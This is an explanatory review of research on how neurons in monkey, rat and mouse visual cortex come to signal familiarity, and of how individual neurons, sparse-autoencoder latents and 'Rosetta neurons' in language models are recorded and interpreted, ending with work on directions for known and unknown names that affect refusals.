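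The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot while pictures appeared for 300 milliseconds each. They had already seen 60 of the pictures hundreds of times. Another 120 pictures, of human faces, monkey faces and whole monkeys, were new at the start. The monkeys saw half of these 10 times a day and the other half 40 times a day.

On the first day, the neurons responded more strongly to new pictures than to well-known ones, mainly between 200 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Over the following weeks, this late part of the response to the new pictures declined. In one neuron it disappeared after about two and a half weeks, while the early part remained after five weeks. Responses to the well-known pictures stayed about the same.

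Koyano and colleagues measured the speed of the decline by fitting a curve to each neuron's responses to each picture:

y = a + b × e^(−(x − 1)/τ)

Here y is the firing rate on day x, a is the part of the response that remains, and b is the part that disappears. The time constant, τ, is the number of days it takes for the disappearing part to shrink to 37 percent of its original size. For pictures shown ten times a day, the median τ was 4.2 days. At that rate, 95 percent of the decline would be over in less than two weeks. However, only 16 percent of the combinations of neuron and picture changed clearly enough to be included, so the median does not describe the rest. The longest time constants were close to 30 days, but the analysis left out any slower declines.

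Showing a picture 40 times a day instead of ten made the decline only slightly faster, reducing the median to 3.3 days. Koyano and colleagues suggest that only a limited number of showings each day contribute to the decline, and that the brain may consolidate the change overnight.

The time constant also depended much more on the neuron than on the picture. Some neurons changed within days while their neighbours took weeks, so the number of neurons with a weakened response grew as a picture became more familiar. The team thinks this could give the brain a graded signal of familiarity.

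Two checks make other explanations less likely. New pictures introduced partway through the experiment still produced strong responses, which then declined in turn, so the neurons had not just become less responsive to everything, and the wires had not drifted away from them. The monkeys' pupils, which widen with attention, showed no significant change, so the decline probably wasn't due to the monkeys paying less attention to pictures they knew.

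### A weaker response is not always a more selective one

Earlier studies had found that neurons in the inferotemporal cortex become more selective for pictures the animal knows well. Koyano and colleagues found no such change. The invented firing rates below show how a response can weaken with or without sharper tuning:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Average | Rolls's a |
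|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.77 |
| After, all responses halved | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.77 |
| After, tuning sharpened | 44 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 0.46 |

The last column shows the graded measure that Rolls uses, which is lower for more selective cells. Halving every response lowers the average but does not change the measure. In the last row, the cell responds more to its best picture and less to the others. If many cells change in this way, each picture strongly activates fewer of them, and the population's response also becomes sparser.

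The findings may conflict because the cells or the stimuli differed. Koyano and colleagues point out that face cells are already specialized and that their study's pictures were not designed to detect fine changes in tuning.

### Rats that saw pictures and rats that explored objects

The perirhinal cortex lies next to the inferotemporal cortex, and rats need it to recognize objects they have explored before. Yet recordings from rats exploring objects had provided little evidence that perirhinal neurons distinguish new objects from familiar ones. To find out why, von Linstow Roloff, Muller and Brown (2016) recorded from this region in two situations in *Finding and Not Finding Rat Perirhinal Neuronal Responses to Novelty*.

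In the first experiment, five rats stood in front of two screens that showed the same picture for two seconds, and received a drop of juice near the end. Some pictures were new and others were familiar from earlier days. Each picture appeared twice in a row. Of 120 neurons, 30 responded during the task, and 19 of these responded differently to more and less familiar pictures. Fourteen of the 19 responded less to the more familiar ones.

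Because each picture appeared twice, the researchers could tell several kinds of neuron apart. For a neuron that responds less to familiar pictures, the patterns are as follows:

| Type | Neurons | New picture, first showing | New picture, second showing | Well-known picture, first showing | Well-known picture, second showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4 | strong | weak | weak | weak |
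| Recency | 6 | strong | weak | strong | weak |
| Familiarity | 6 | strong | strong | weak | weak |

The remaining three neurons fitted none of these patterns. An experiment with only new pictures, each shown twice, could not have distinguished the novelty neurons from the recency neurons, and it would have missed the familiarity neurons.

In the second experiment, two other rats explored an arena containing two identical objects built from Duplo bricks. Twenty minutes later they returned to the arena, which now held a copy of the same object and a new one. Eight of 15 neurons changed their firing near the objects, but none of the eight distinguished the new object from the familiar one, although the researchers had chosen groups of cells that responded to pictures. During this selection, one neuron responded more to new pictures than to repeated ones, but it showed no such difference with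 the objects.

von Linstow Roloff and colleagues think the signal was present but that their method could not detect it. They had averaged over more than 20 pictures in the first experiment but had only two objects in the second. Most responses to pictures lasted less than a second, and nobody knew exactly when a rat first noticed an object. If a neuron doubled its firing for half a second and the rat spent a minute near the object, the average rate would rise by less than 1 percent. The pictures also came with juice, whereas the food in the arena had no close connection with the objects, and perirhinal responses are hard to find when a rat has no reason to pay attention.

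These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment can't separate them because the two situations differed in all these ways at once. It does show that failing to find a familiarity signal in a region is weak evidence that the region has none.

### New textures in the mouse visual cortex

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded 20,547 to 89,577 neurons at a time in mice. The mice ran through virtual corridors with textures on the walls, such as leaves or circles. Some mice could get water in the leaf corridor, while others ran through the same corridors without reward.

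After the mice had learned one leaf texture and one circle texture, the team introduced a different section of the leaf photograph. The team counted the neurons that responded more strongly to the new leaves than to the familiar circles, with a d′ of at least 0.3, where d′ is the difference between a neuron's average responses to the two textures relative to the variation in those responses.

Many neurons in V1 and the lateral visual areas met this criterion at first. After another week of exposure, substantially fewer did, while the number that preferred the original leaf texture had changed little or not at all. The new texture had the same effect in both groups of mice, so reward can't explain the effect.

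The count is a less direct measure than the firing rates in the monkey study. A neuron can drop out of the count because it responds less to the new leaves, responds more to the circles, or varies more in its responses. Exposure had the opposite effect in visual areas nearer the midline, where more neurons distinguished between the two leaf textures in experienced mice than in mice that had never seen them.

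### A circuit that learns from repeated images

Models can show what kind of learning would produce these effects. Wang, Niu and Lee (2024), in *Manifold Transform by Recurrent Cortical Circuit Enhances Robust Encoding of Familiar Stimuli*, simulated a piece of V1 with excitatory and inhibitory cells. Only the connections between excitatory cells could change. They followed the BCM rule, a version of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together:

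change in the weight from cell j to cell i ∝ rⱼ × rᵢ × (rᵢ − θᵢ)/θᵢ

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the firing rates of cells i and j, and θᵢ is a threshold that follows the recent average of rᵢ². Suppose the threshold is 2 and cell j fires at 1. If cell i fires at 3, the change is 1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so the connection strengthens. If cell i fires at 1, the change is 1 × 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5, so it weakens. The model also kept the total strength of each cell's incoming excitatory connections constant.

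The rule therefore strengthens a cell's strongest responses and reduces its weaker ones. After repeated exposure to a small set of images, about 10 percent of the cells had changed their response to any given image. Most of these responded less, and a few of the most active responded more. As a result, the average response fell, each cell's tuning sharpened and the population's activity became sparser. The circuit also became better at recognizing noisy versions of the images.

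### Fast weights in an autoencoder

In *Modeling Rapid Contextual Learning in the Visual Cortex*, Li, Wang and Lee (2025) asked whether a modern deep network would change in similar ways. They used an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into an internal code and reconstructs the image from that code. The encoder was CLIP's vision transformer, already trained on images with text.

They wanted the network to learn new images quickly without losing what it already knew. An idea from the 1980s is to give a network two sets of weights, slow ones for lasting knowledge and fast ones for temporary memories. Li and colleagues added the fast weights to the three matrices in each layer that control attention, the process by which different parts of the image exchange information. For each matrix W, the layer uses

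W′ = W + BA

where W stays frozen and A and B can change. B has only eight columns and A only eight rows. In a layer that is 768 units wide, W has 589,824 entries, while A and B together have 12,288, or about 2 percent as many. This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is a common way to adapt large networks cheaply.

The fast weights change through ordinary training:

1. The network receives a clean photograph and reconstructs it. There were four photographs in all.
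2. The loss, L, measures the error as the mean squared difference between the pixels plus 0.1 times the mean absolute difference.
3. Back-propagation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. In its simplest form, the update is B ← B − ε ∂L/∂B, and likewise for A, where ε is the learning rate.
4. The process repeats for 100 passes through the photographs.

The weight change depends on the reconstruction error rather than on which units were active together, so this is not a Hebbian rule. The fast weights are also not faster than the others in any strict sense. Apart from the frozen attention matrices, the rest of the network learned at the same time from the same loss, and nothing made the fast weights fade afterwards.

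Li and colleagues compared whole layers before and after exposure, using one summary vector per layer. Noisy versions of the same photograph moved closer together relative to the distance between different photographs, as they had in the V1 model. The early layers also became more similar to the top layer, which the team took to represent the whole image. Both effects were stronger with the fast weights than in a network whose entire encoder had been trained in the usual way.

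Attention also spread from the main object to more of the picture. With the fast weights, the attention maps matched the outline of the object or its background with an IoU above 0.6 in some layers, compared with almost zero without them. But the fast weights may mainly have raised attention above the scoring threshold. The score uses the better match, so a map that exceeded the threshold everywhere would score at least 0.5, while a score near zero means that almost nothing exceeded it.

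The study does not show that the autoencoder reproduces the lower average response, sharper tuning or sparser activity found in the brain. Li and colleagues give these effects as the reason for their model but did not measure them or record single units. Noisy versions of an image can move closer together whether the average activation rises or falls. All the test images were versions of the four training photographs, so it is unclear whether the changes were specific to familiar images.

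### A network that learns to weaken its response to repeats

Tyulmankov, Yang and Abbott (2022), in *Meta-learning synaptic plasticity and memory addressing for continual familiarity detection*, trained a network to report whether it had seen each item before. The items were random patterns of +1s and −1s in an endless sequence, and some of them reappeared after R steps. The network, HebbFF, is feedforward, but part of its input weights change at every step:

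h(t) = σ((W + A(t))x(t) + b)

A(t + 1) = λA(t) + ηh(t)x(t)ᵀ

Here x is the pattern, h is the set of hidden activations and σ is the sigmoid function. W is fixed, while A holds the memory. Each step shrinks A by a factor λ, then adds η times the product of each hidden activation and each input. The response to a repeated pattern is stronger if η is positive, which makes the rule Hebbian, and weaker if η is negative, which makes it anti-Hebbian.

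The researchers used back-propagation to find the values of W, b, λ, η and the output weights that worked best over many sequences, then froze them. After that, only A changed. The learned η was usually negative, especially when the interval between repeats was long.

A worked example shows how one showing can silence a unit. Suppose there are 100 inputs, η is −0.1, λ is 0.98 and a hidden unit has a net input of 3 for a new pattern. When the pattern returns, each of its 100 inputs matches the stored copy, so the unit's net input changes by −0.1 × 0.95 × 100 = −9.5, reduced by a factor of 0.98 for each further step. Ignoring the effects of other patterns, the activations are:

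| Showing | Net input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Repeat on the next step | −6.5 | 0.00 |
| Repeat after 20 steps | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Repeat after 100 steps | 1.7 | 0.85 |

A different random pattern matches the stored copy at about half of its inputs, so the effects of the matching and mismatching inputs mostly cancel. The suppression is therefore specific to the stored pattern, and it fades with time.

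The anti-Hebbian rule worked over longer intervals than the Hebbian one. A repeated pattern hardly activates the hidden units, so it hardly changes A, and older memories last longer. The fixed weights also helped by sending each new pattern to a few units. The longest interval at which the network was still 99 percent accurate grew with the number of changeable weights, roughly as 0.10 × (number of weights)^0.79. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, this interval is about 145 steps.

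Tyulmankov and colleagues also trained a recurrent network with frozen weights, which could store memories only in its activity. It learned to recognize patterns that reappeared after three steps but failed at intervals it had not been trained on. HebbFF performed better at new intervals because a stored pattern keeps the same form in A and only gets weaker.

HebbFF was compared with recordings from Meyer and Rust (2018), *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex*. In that experiment, two monkeys saw each picture twice, 4.5 seconds to 4.8 minutes apart, and reported whether they had seen it before. The average response of 799 units was about 11 percent lower for an immediate repeat, and the difference shrank with longer delays. A weighted sum of the units' responses predicted the monkeys' answers better than the total number of spikes did. Weighted sums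 had a similar advantage in HebbFF, because some of its hidden units carried no reliable familiarity signal.

The three models explain different things:

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Tyulmankov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives learning | firing of connected cells | reconstruction error | activity of inputs and hidden units |
| Lower average response | yes | not measured | yes |
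| Sharper tuning | yes | not measured | not measured |
| Sparser activity | yes | not measured | yes, repeats nearly silence the layer |
| Reports whether an item is familiar | no | no | yes |

None of the three models explains the slow decline that Koyano and colleagues found. In all three, every showing can change the weights, so 40 showings a day should have much more effect than ten unless something limits the daily change. HebbFF's hidden units also go nearly silent, which is much more extreme than an 11 percent drop, although that drop is an average over many cells, some of which may not have been involved in the task.

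Familiarity can strengthen a response rather than weaken it. In *Familiarity Detection is an Intrinsic Property of Cortical Microcircuits*, Zhang, Ju and colleagues (2017) simulated a network of spiking neurons that responded more strongly to a face it had been shown before. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes a simpler rule that adds each input pattern to an output unit's weights, which makes the unit more likely to fire when the pattern returns.

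### Telling familiarity from image content

Pictures also differ in how strongly they excite neurons when they are new. Jaegle, Mehrpour and colleagues (2019) found in *Population response magnitude variation in inferotemporal cortex predicts image memorability* that easily remembered pictures produce stronger responses in monkey inferotemporal cortex. Trained image classifiers also responded more strongly to some pictures than to others. Even a frozen network could therefore seem to have a familiarity signal if the "old" and "new" pictures happened to differ in this way.

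The pictures that are easiest to remember produce the strongest responses, which is a puzzle if the brain judges familiarity by how weak the response is. Bohn, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving a paradox about how vision is transformed into familiarity*, found that repetition lowered the average response in the inferotemporal cortex by 7.6 percent. Suppose a memorable picture produces 120 spikes when new and a forgettable one produces 100. On its second showing, the memorable picture still produces about 111, more than the forgettable one did when new, so no threshold on the number of spikes can classify both showings correctly.

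A weighted sum of several cells' responses can separate the effects of repetition and memorability. Suppose a more memorable picture adds two spikes to cell A and one to cell B, while repetition removes one spike from each. Then A − 2B is the same for memorable and forgettable pictures, since 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, but rises by 1 when a picture is repeated. Bohn and colleagues found that a sum with weights chosen in a similar way predicted the monkeys' memory well. In the hippocampus, repetition weakened the average response by 4.6 percent, but memorability had little effect on it. This fits the idea that the brain separates the two signals between visual cortex and the hippocampus, though the recordings don't show how.

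To show that a unit signals familiarity, an experiment has to rule out several other explanations:

| Other explanation | Control | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new pictures differ in content | record each picture both as new and as repeated | Meyer and Rust |
| The unit has become less responsive to everything | introduce new pictures late in the experiment | Koyano and colleagues |
| The unit signals only that a picture was recent | compare new and well-known pictures at both showings | von Linstow Roloff and colleagues |
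| Reward caused the change | give some animals the same exposure without reward | Zhong and colleagues |

The effect should also appear with pictures that were not used to choose the unit. In a network such as HebbFF, a researcher can rerun the same sequence with the changeable weights held at zero. Any remaining difference in the unit's response to old and new pictures must come from their content.

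A unit could pass these tests and still respond to something other than familiarity. Tyulmankov and colleagues built a simplified HebbFF in which a few of the inputs select one hidden unit for each new pattern. The network reports a pattern as familiar if every hidden unit is silent. With 32 hidden units, each is silent for 31 of every 32 new patterns because the inputs select other units for those patterns. If a unit is active, the pattern is probably new, but if it is silent, a researcher has to record the others to tell whether the pattern is familiar.

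## Single neurons in large language models

A large language model is a network trained to predict text. Most current ones are transformers, in which attention layers move information between positions in the text and feedforward layers process each position separately. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the hidden units of the feedforward layers.

Researchers record single neurons in large language models much as others recorded the units of smaller networks, but there is far more text than anyone can inspect, and most of the neurons respond to several unrelated things. In much recent work, researchers therefore record learned directions, which are patterns over many neurons, instead of single neurons. The difference matters for claims about familiarity because some of the best-known "units" for familiar names are learned directions rather than neurons.

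### One activation for every token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. Each neuron in a feedforward layer takes in one token's hidden state and calculates its activation as any other hidden unit does. The layer then multiplies the activations by a second set of weights and adds the result to the hidden state, as *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* explains.

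A neuron therefore has an activation for every token, and each row of the recording table is a token in its context. The same word can produce different activations in different sentences, because attention has already brought information from other words into the hidden state.

A table of activations for ten million tokens and the 36,864 neurons of Pythia-160M, a small model, would have about 369 billion entries. Researchers therefore usually reduce each neuron's column to a list of the 10 or 20 passages that activate it most strongly, with the active tokens highlighted. They may add a histogram, which shows how often the neuron is active but not on which tokens, so the interpretation still depends mostly on the top passages.

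### A neuron with a different meaning in each collection of text

The butterfly unit in AlexNet showed that high precision among a unit's strongest responses is a poor guide to its weaker ones. In language models, researchers can misinterpret a neuron even from its strongest responses.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model from 2018. They found that the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 had different subjects in different collections of text. In questions from Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have reached a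 clear interpretation of the neuron, but which interpretation would have depended on the collection.

Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random or consisted of the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets but only 14 percent of the random ones. The patterns were real, but they changed with the collection of text the sentences came from, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

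Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common. Similarly, the northernmost towns of Italy are mostly German-speaking, but it would be a mistake to conclude that "north" means German-speaking.

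Random directions produced patterns in 82 percent of their sets of top examples, as often as the neurons did. A consistent set of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a special unit. This result contrasts with the image networks in which random mixtures of units matched fewer concepts than the original units did.

The contrast may come from how "neuron" was defined. The neurons recorded were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state at a special token that represents the whole sentence, so each had one value per sentence. Unlike feedforward neurons, these coordinates don't each pass through an activation function. The team informally checked earlier layers and believed the illusion occurred there too, but it didn't test feedforward neurons.

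Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. For 5.9 percent of the word-neuron pairs the team examined, the word's frequency either rose steadily with activation in both the novels and one set of Wikipedia passages or fell steadily in both. About 3 percent would be expected if the two collections were unrelated. The team recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets.

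### Descriptions written by another model

A large model has too many neurons for people to read even 20 passages for each one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the task in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on text. Each description's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

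This is a better test than whether a description fits the top examples, because if a neuron also responds to other things, its activity will differ from the prediction. The team produced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, about 1,000 of these, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8. A low score can mean that the description is bad or that no short description would fit. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote, so some of the low scores were probably due to bad descriptions. OpenAI, where the team worked, also reports that neurons were easier to describe in models trained with different activation functions.

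*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the descriptions. A neuron described as representing a concept had to be active for all text that referred to the concept and for no other text, and changing its activation had to change what the model did with the concept. Even the highest-confidence descriptions from GPT-4's method had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concepts described.

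### Units for sentiment and grammatical number

Some units in earlier language models were easier to interpret. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found one that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict text. In 2019, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues used lesions to find units for grammatical number (*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*).

Their recurrent network had two layers of 650 hidden units and was trained to predict words in Wikipedia. To choose between "greets" and "greet" in "the boys near the car …", it has to retain the information that the subject is plural while it processes a singular noun. The team held each of the 1,300 units at 0, one at a time, and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one.

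Only two units were consistently necessary when the nouns differed in number:

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The **boys** near the car greet … | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The **boy** near the cars greets … | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The **boys** near the cars greet … | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| The **boy** near the car greets … | 99.2% | little change | little change |
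| The **boys** greet … | 100% | little change | little change |

(Little change means a drop of less than 10 percent.) Unit 776 was necessary for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones.

Recordings showed how the units preserve the number of the subject. Each has a memory value, C, which changes at every word:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜC̃ₜ

C̃ is the new information, i controls how much of it enters, and f controls how much of the old value remains. At the subject, i rises and the unit stores whether the subject is singular or plural. During "near the car", f stays near 1 and i stays low, so "car" hardly affects the memory. The units' outgoing weights then favour verbs that agree with the subject.

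Other units also encoded number, but they tracked that of the most recent noun. This is misleading in "the boys near the car greet", where the most recent noun is "car". In simple sentences such as "the boys greet", the most recent noun is the subject, so the distributed code was sufficient and lesioning units 776 and 988 did little damage.

Without the constructed sentences, the team would have missed the singular unit, 988. On sentences taken from real text, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

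Lakretz and colleagues call the two units grandmother cells. Their evidence is stronger than a selective recording alone, because the lesions impaired performance on one grammatical number and spared the other. But they plot only average activations for each type of sentence, which doesn't show whether the activations for singular and plural subjects ever overlap, so the units may not be localist in the strict sense.

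### More features than neurons

Most neurons in large language models are harder to interpret than these two. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Neuroscientists face a similar problem, called mixed selectivity, which He and colleagues list among the issues the two fields share.

A leading explanation, which Elhage and colleagues explored in toy models, is that a model may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern and letting the patterns overlap. Features here are properties of text that help predict the next word, such as being in French or being part of a date, and text contains a huge number of them.

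An invented example with four neurons shows how six features could fit:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| baseball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| computer code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| chemistry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| song titles | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to French, dates and baseball. The next layer can still detect French with a unit that computes max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1), where n₁ and n₂ are the activations of neurons 1 and 2. The result is 1 for French and 0 for each of the other five features.

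This works only when one feature is active at a time. French and song titles together switch on all four neurons, and so do dates and chemistry, or baseball and computer code. This ambiguity is the superposition catastrophe from the short-term memory networks. In its newer sense, "superposition" refers to the storage scheme itself, which can lead to the catastrophe, though the risk is small if the features are rarely active. If each of the six features is independently active on 1 percent of tokens, two or more coincide on only about 0.15 percent of tokens. If each is active on 30 percent, that rises to 58 percent.

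Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses this scheme. Even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, two features can be mixed across two neurons, as in the earlier example of a face and a house, and both neurons will look polysemantic. A neuron may also respond to a single property that people don't recognize, so its top examples seem unrelated.

### Recording learned directions instead of neurons

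If features are patterns over many neurons, the patterns are a more natural thing to record. A sparse autoencoder, the second network that Colin and colleagues used with vision transformers, searches for them automatically. It takes in a model's activations x, which may come from the hidden state or a feedforward layer. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write it as

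f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f, whose entries are known as latents. The second tries to reconstruct x from them. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most latents at 0 for any given token, for instance by minimizing

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active latents)

where λ sets how strongly training favours few active latents. Each latent has its own direction, the pattern that it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. In the example with four neurons, an autoencoder with six latents could give each feature its own latent, and the one for French could use the same calculation as the French detector above.

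A researcher can then record a latent just like a neuron, with an activation for each token, a histogram and a list of top passages. But the latent comes from training the autoencoder and isn't part of the language model, so a clear recording doesn't establish that the model uses the latent's direction. To test this, researchers add the direction to the model's activations or remove it, and see whether the output changes.

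Learned directions can also be hard to interpret. Many autoencoders have dense latents, which are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens and whose meaning is unclear from their activations alone. To test whether these were just a product of the autoencoder's training, Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' directions from the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents, and removing the same number of other latents did not have this effect. The dense signals therefore seem to come from the language model.

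Some dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a particular letter. In another group, what the latents seem to represent depends on the text, as with neuron 221 in BERT. In one passage, a pair of these latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

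Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by adding one direction or the other while the model continued a passage. Another language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, 2 to 5 percent of judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same passage, compared with 53 to 80 percent when they came from elsewhere. The directions might track the current topic, whatever it is. If so, no list of top examples from different texts would reveal their role.

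### Rosetta neurons

Single neurons remain relevant alongside sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reported that Rosetta neurons, which have close counterparts in a separately trained model, become more numerous and more selective as models get larger.

To find Rosetta neurons, the researchers ran two models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. Models may split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared. They then kept only the pairs in which each neuron was the other's strongest match.

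The rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matches could be weak. But when the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer corresponded to the same text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Untrained models also had few matches, and the number of matches didn't grow steadily with model size.

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons, R, followed a power law:

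R = cNᵅ

where N is the number of neurons, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but that these make up a smaller share of the total. Image models with up to 5 billion parameters had exponents in the same range.

Larger models often differ in their training as well. As a control, the researchers compared pairs of Pythia models that had the same size and training recipe but different random seeds. After 300 billion tokens of training, the counts were:

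| Parameters | Neurons | Rosetta neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent here was 0.68. Even when two models had the same design and training recipe, most neurons in one had no mutual best match in the other. This is consistent with the poor unit-by-unit matches between copies of an image network.

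The proposed explanation is that features compete for clean representation in a limited number of neurons. The theory ranks features by importance and assumes that the importance of the feature with rank r falls as r^−β, with β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score, s, which compares how much of the variation in its best neuron comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else. The model then distributes isolation as usefully as possible:

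maximize Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

Here wᵣ is a feature's importance, and κN is a budget that grows with the number of neurons. The logarithm means that making a clean neuron even cleaner brings less and less benefit. The solution is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r < r₀, and 0 for all other features

The cutoff r₀ grows roughly as N^(1/β), which is slower than N. If β is 2, a model with four times as many neurons can isolate about twice as many features. When the cutoff doubles, the score of a feature halfway to the old cutoff rises from 3 to 15. In the theory, the expected correlation between that feature's best neurons in two such models rises from 0.75 to 0.94. Less important features remain mixed, and each model mixes them differently, so their neurons don't match.

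The observed exponents test this theory only weakly, because nobody measured β separately and a value between about 1.4 and 2 would fit them. The prediction that only Rosetta neurons should become more selective is a better test. The researchers checked it with kurtosis, the measure that Lehky and colleagues had applied to monkey neurons. As models grew, the kurtosis of the Rosetta neurons' net inputs rose, while that of the other neurons stayed about level or fell slightly. The connections from Rosetta neurons to the output also became concentrated on fewer words.

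Matching may favour selective neurons, since a neuron that responds to one clear feature is easier to match than one that responds to a mixture of features. But this alone wouldn't explain why the matched neurons become more selective in larger models.

In larger Pythia models, more of the Rosetta neurons' strongest activations came from computer code and mathematics. One neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters was so selective for JavaScript that the researchers used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several languages. They selected the functions with the highest activations until they had as much text as the collection contained in JavaScript. This selection had an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for another neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript but was not a Rosetta neuron.

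The JavaScript neuron is much closer to a detector than AlexNet's butterfly unit, at least among samples of code. The test didn't measure how the neuron responds to ordinary prose. The researchers chose this neuron as an example, so it isn't typical of Rosetta neurons.

### Directions for known and unknown names

The short-term memory network's vocabulary served as a list of familiar items. A language model's training text is too large to use this way, and a name may appear in it without the model learning anything about what it refers to. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore defined familiarity by the model's answers. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

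The units they recorded were learned directions, namely latents of sparse autoencoders trained on the model's hidden state. For each latent, they calculated

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

This is the same as the informedness score used for image units, with the threshold fixed at 0. They reversed the subtraction to find latents for unknown names. They ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types to avoid latents that worked only for players or only for films.

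The best latents were in the middle layers. One was active for LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented player Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine". Misspelling Michael Jordan's name as "Joordan" activated the latent for unknown names. That latent was also more active for songs released after the model's training data ended, which makes it less likely that the latent responded only to odd spellings.

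Ferrando and colleagues then intervened on the version of Gemma trained for conversation. They added a multiple of a latent's direction, d, to the hidden state x:

x ← x + αd

Adding the direction for unknown names made the smaller model refuse to answer almost all questions, including one about a famous basketball player. Adding the direction for known names reduced refusals slightly, and in one case made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

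These interventions were very strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. The opposite test is more convincing because it removed the direction for unknown names instead of adding to it. When the team changed the model's weights so that no layer could write in this direction, refusals fell sharply, so the model normally uses it when declining to answer. The direction also made later parts of the model attend less to the name, and this attention normally helps them retrieve facts about it.

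In March 2025, Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on its Transformer Circuits Thread. These units were also learned features rather than neurons, and came from a cross-layer transcoder. This type of model is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses sparse features to reproduce the output of the feedforward layers.

The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that the format of a conversation seems to switch on by default, and a group of "known answer" features that suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answered basketball, and the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. It declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognize. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, such as chess. It sometimes gave an uncertain answer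 instead of "basketball" when they suppressed those features for Jordan.

Strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to produce a refusal for Jordan, and the interventions that did work were large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

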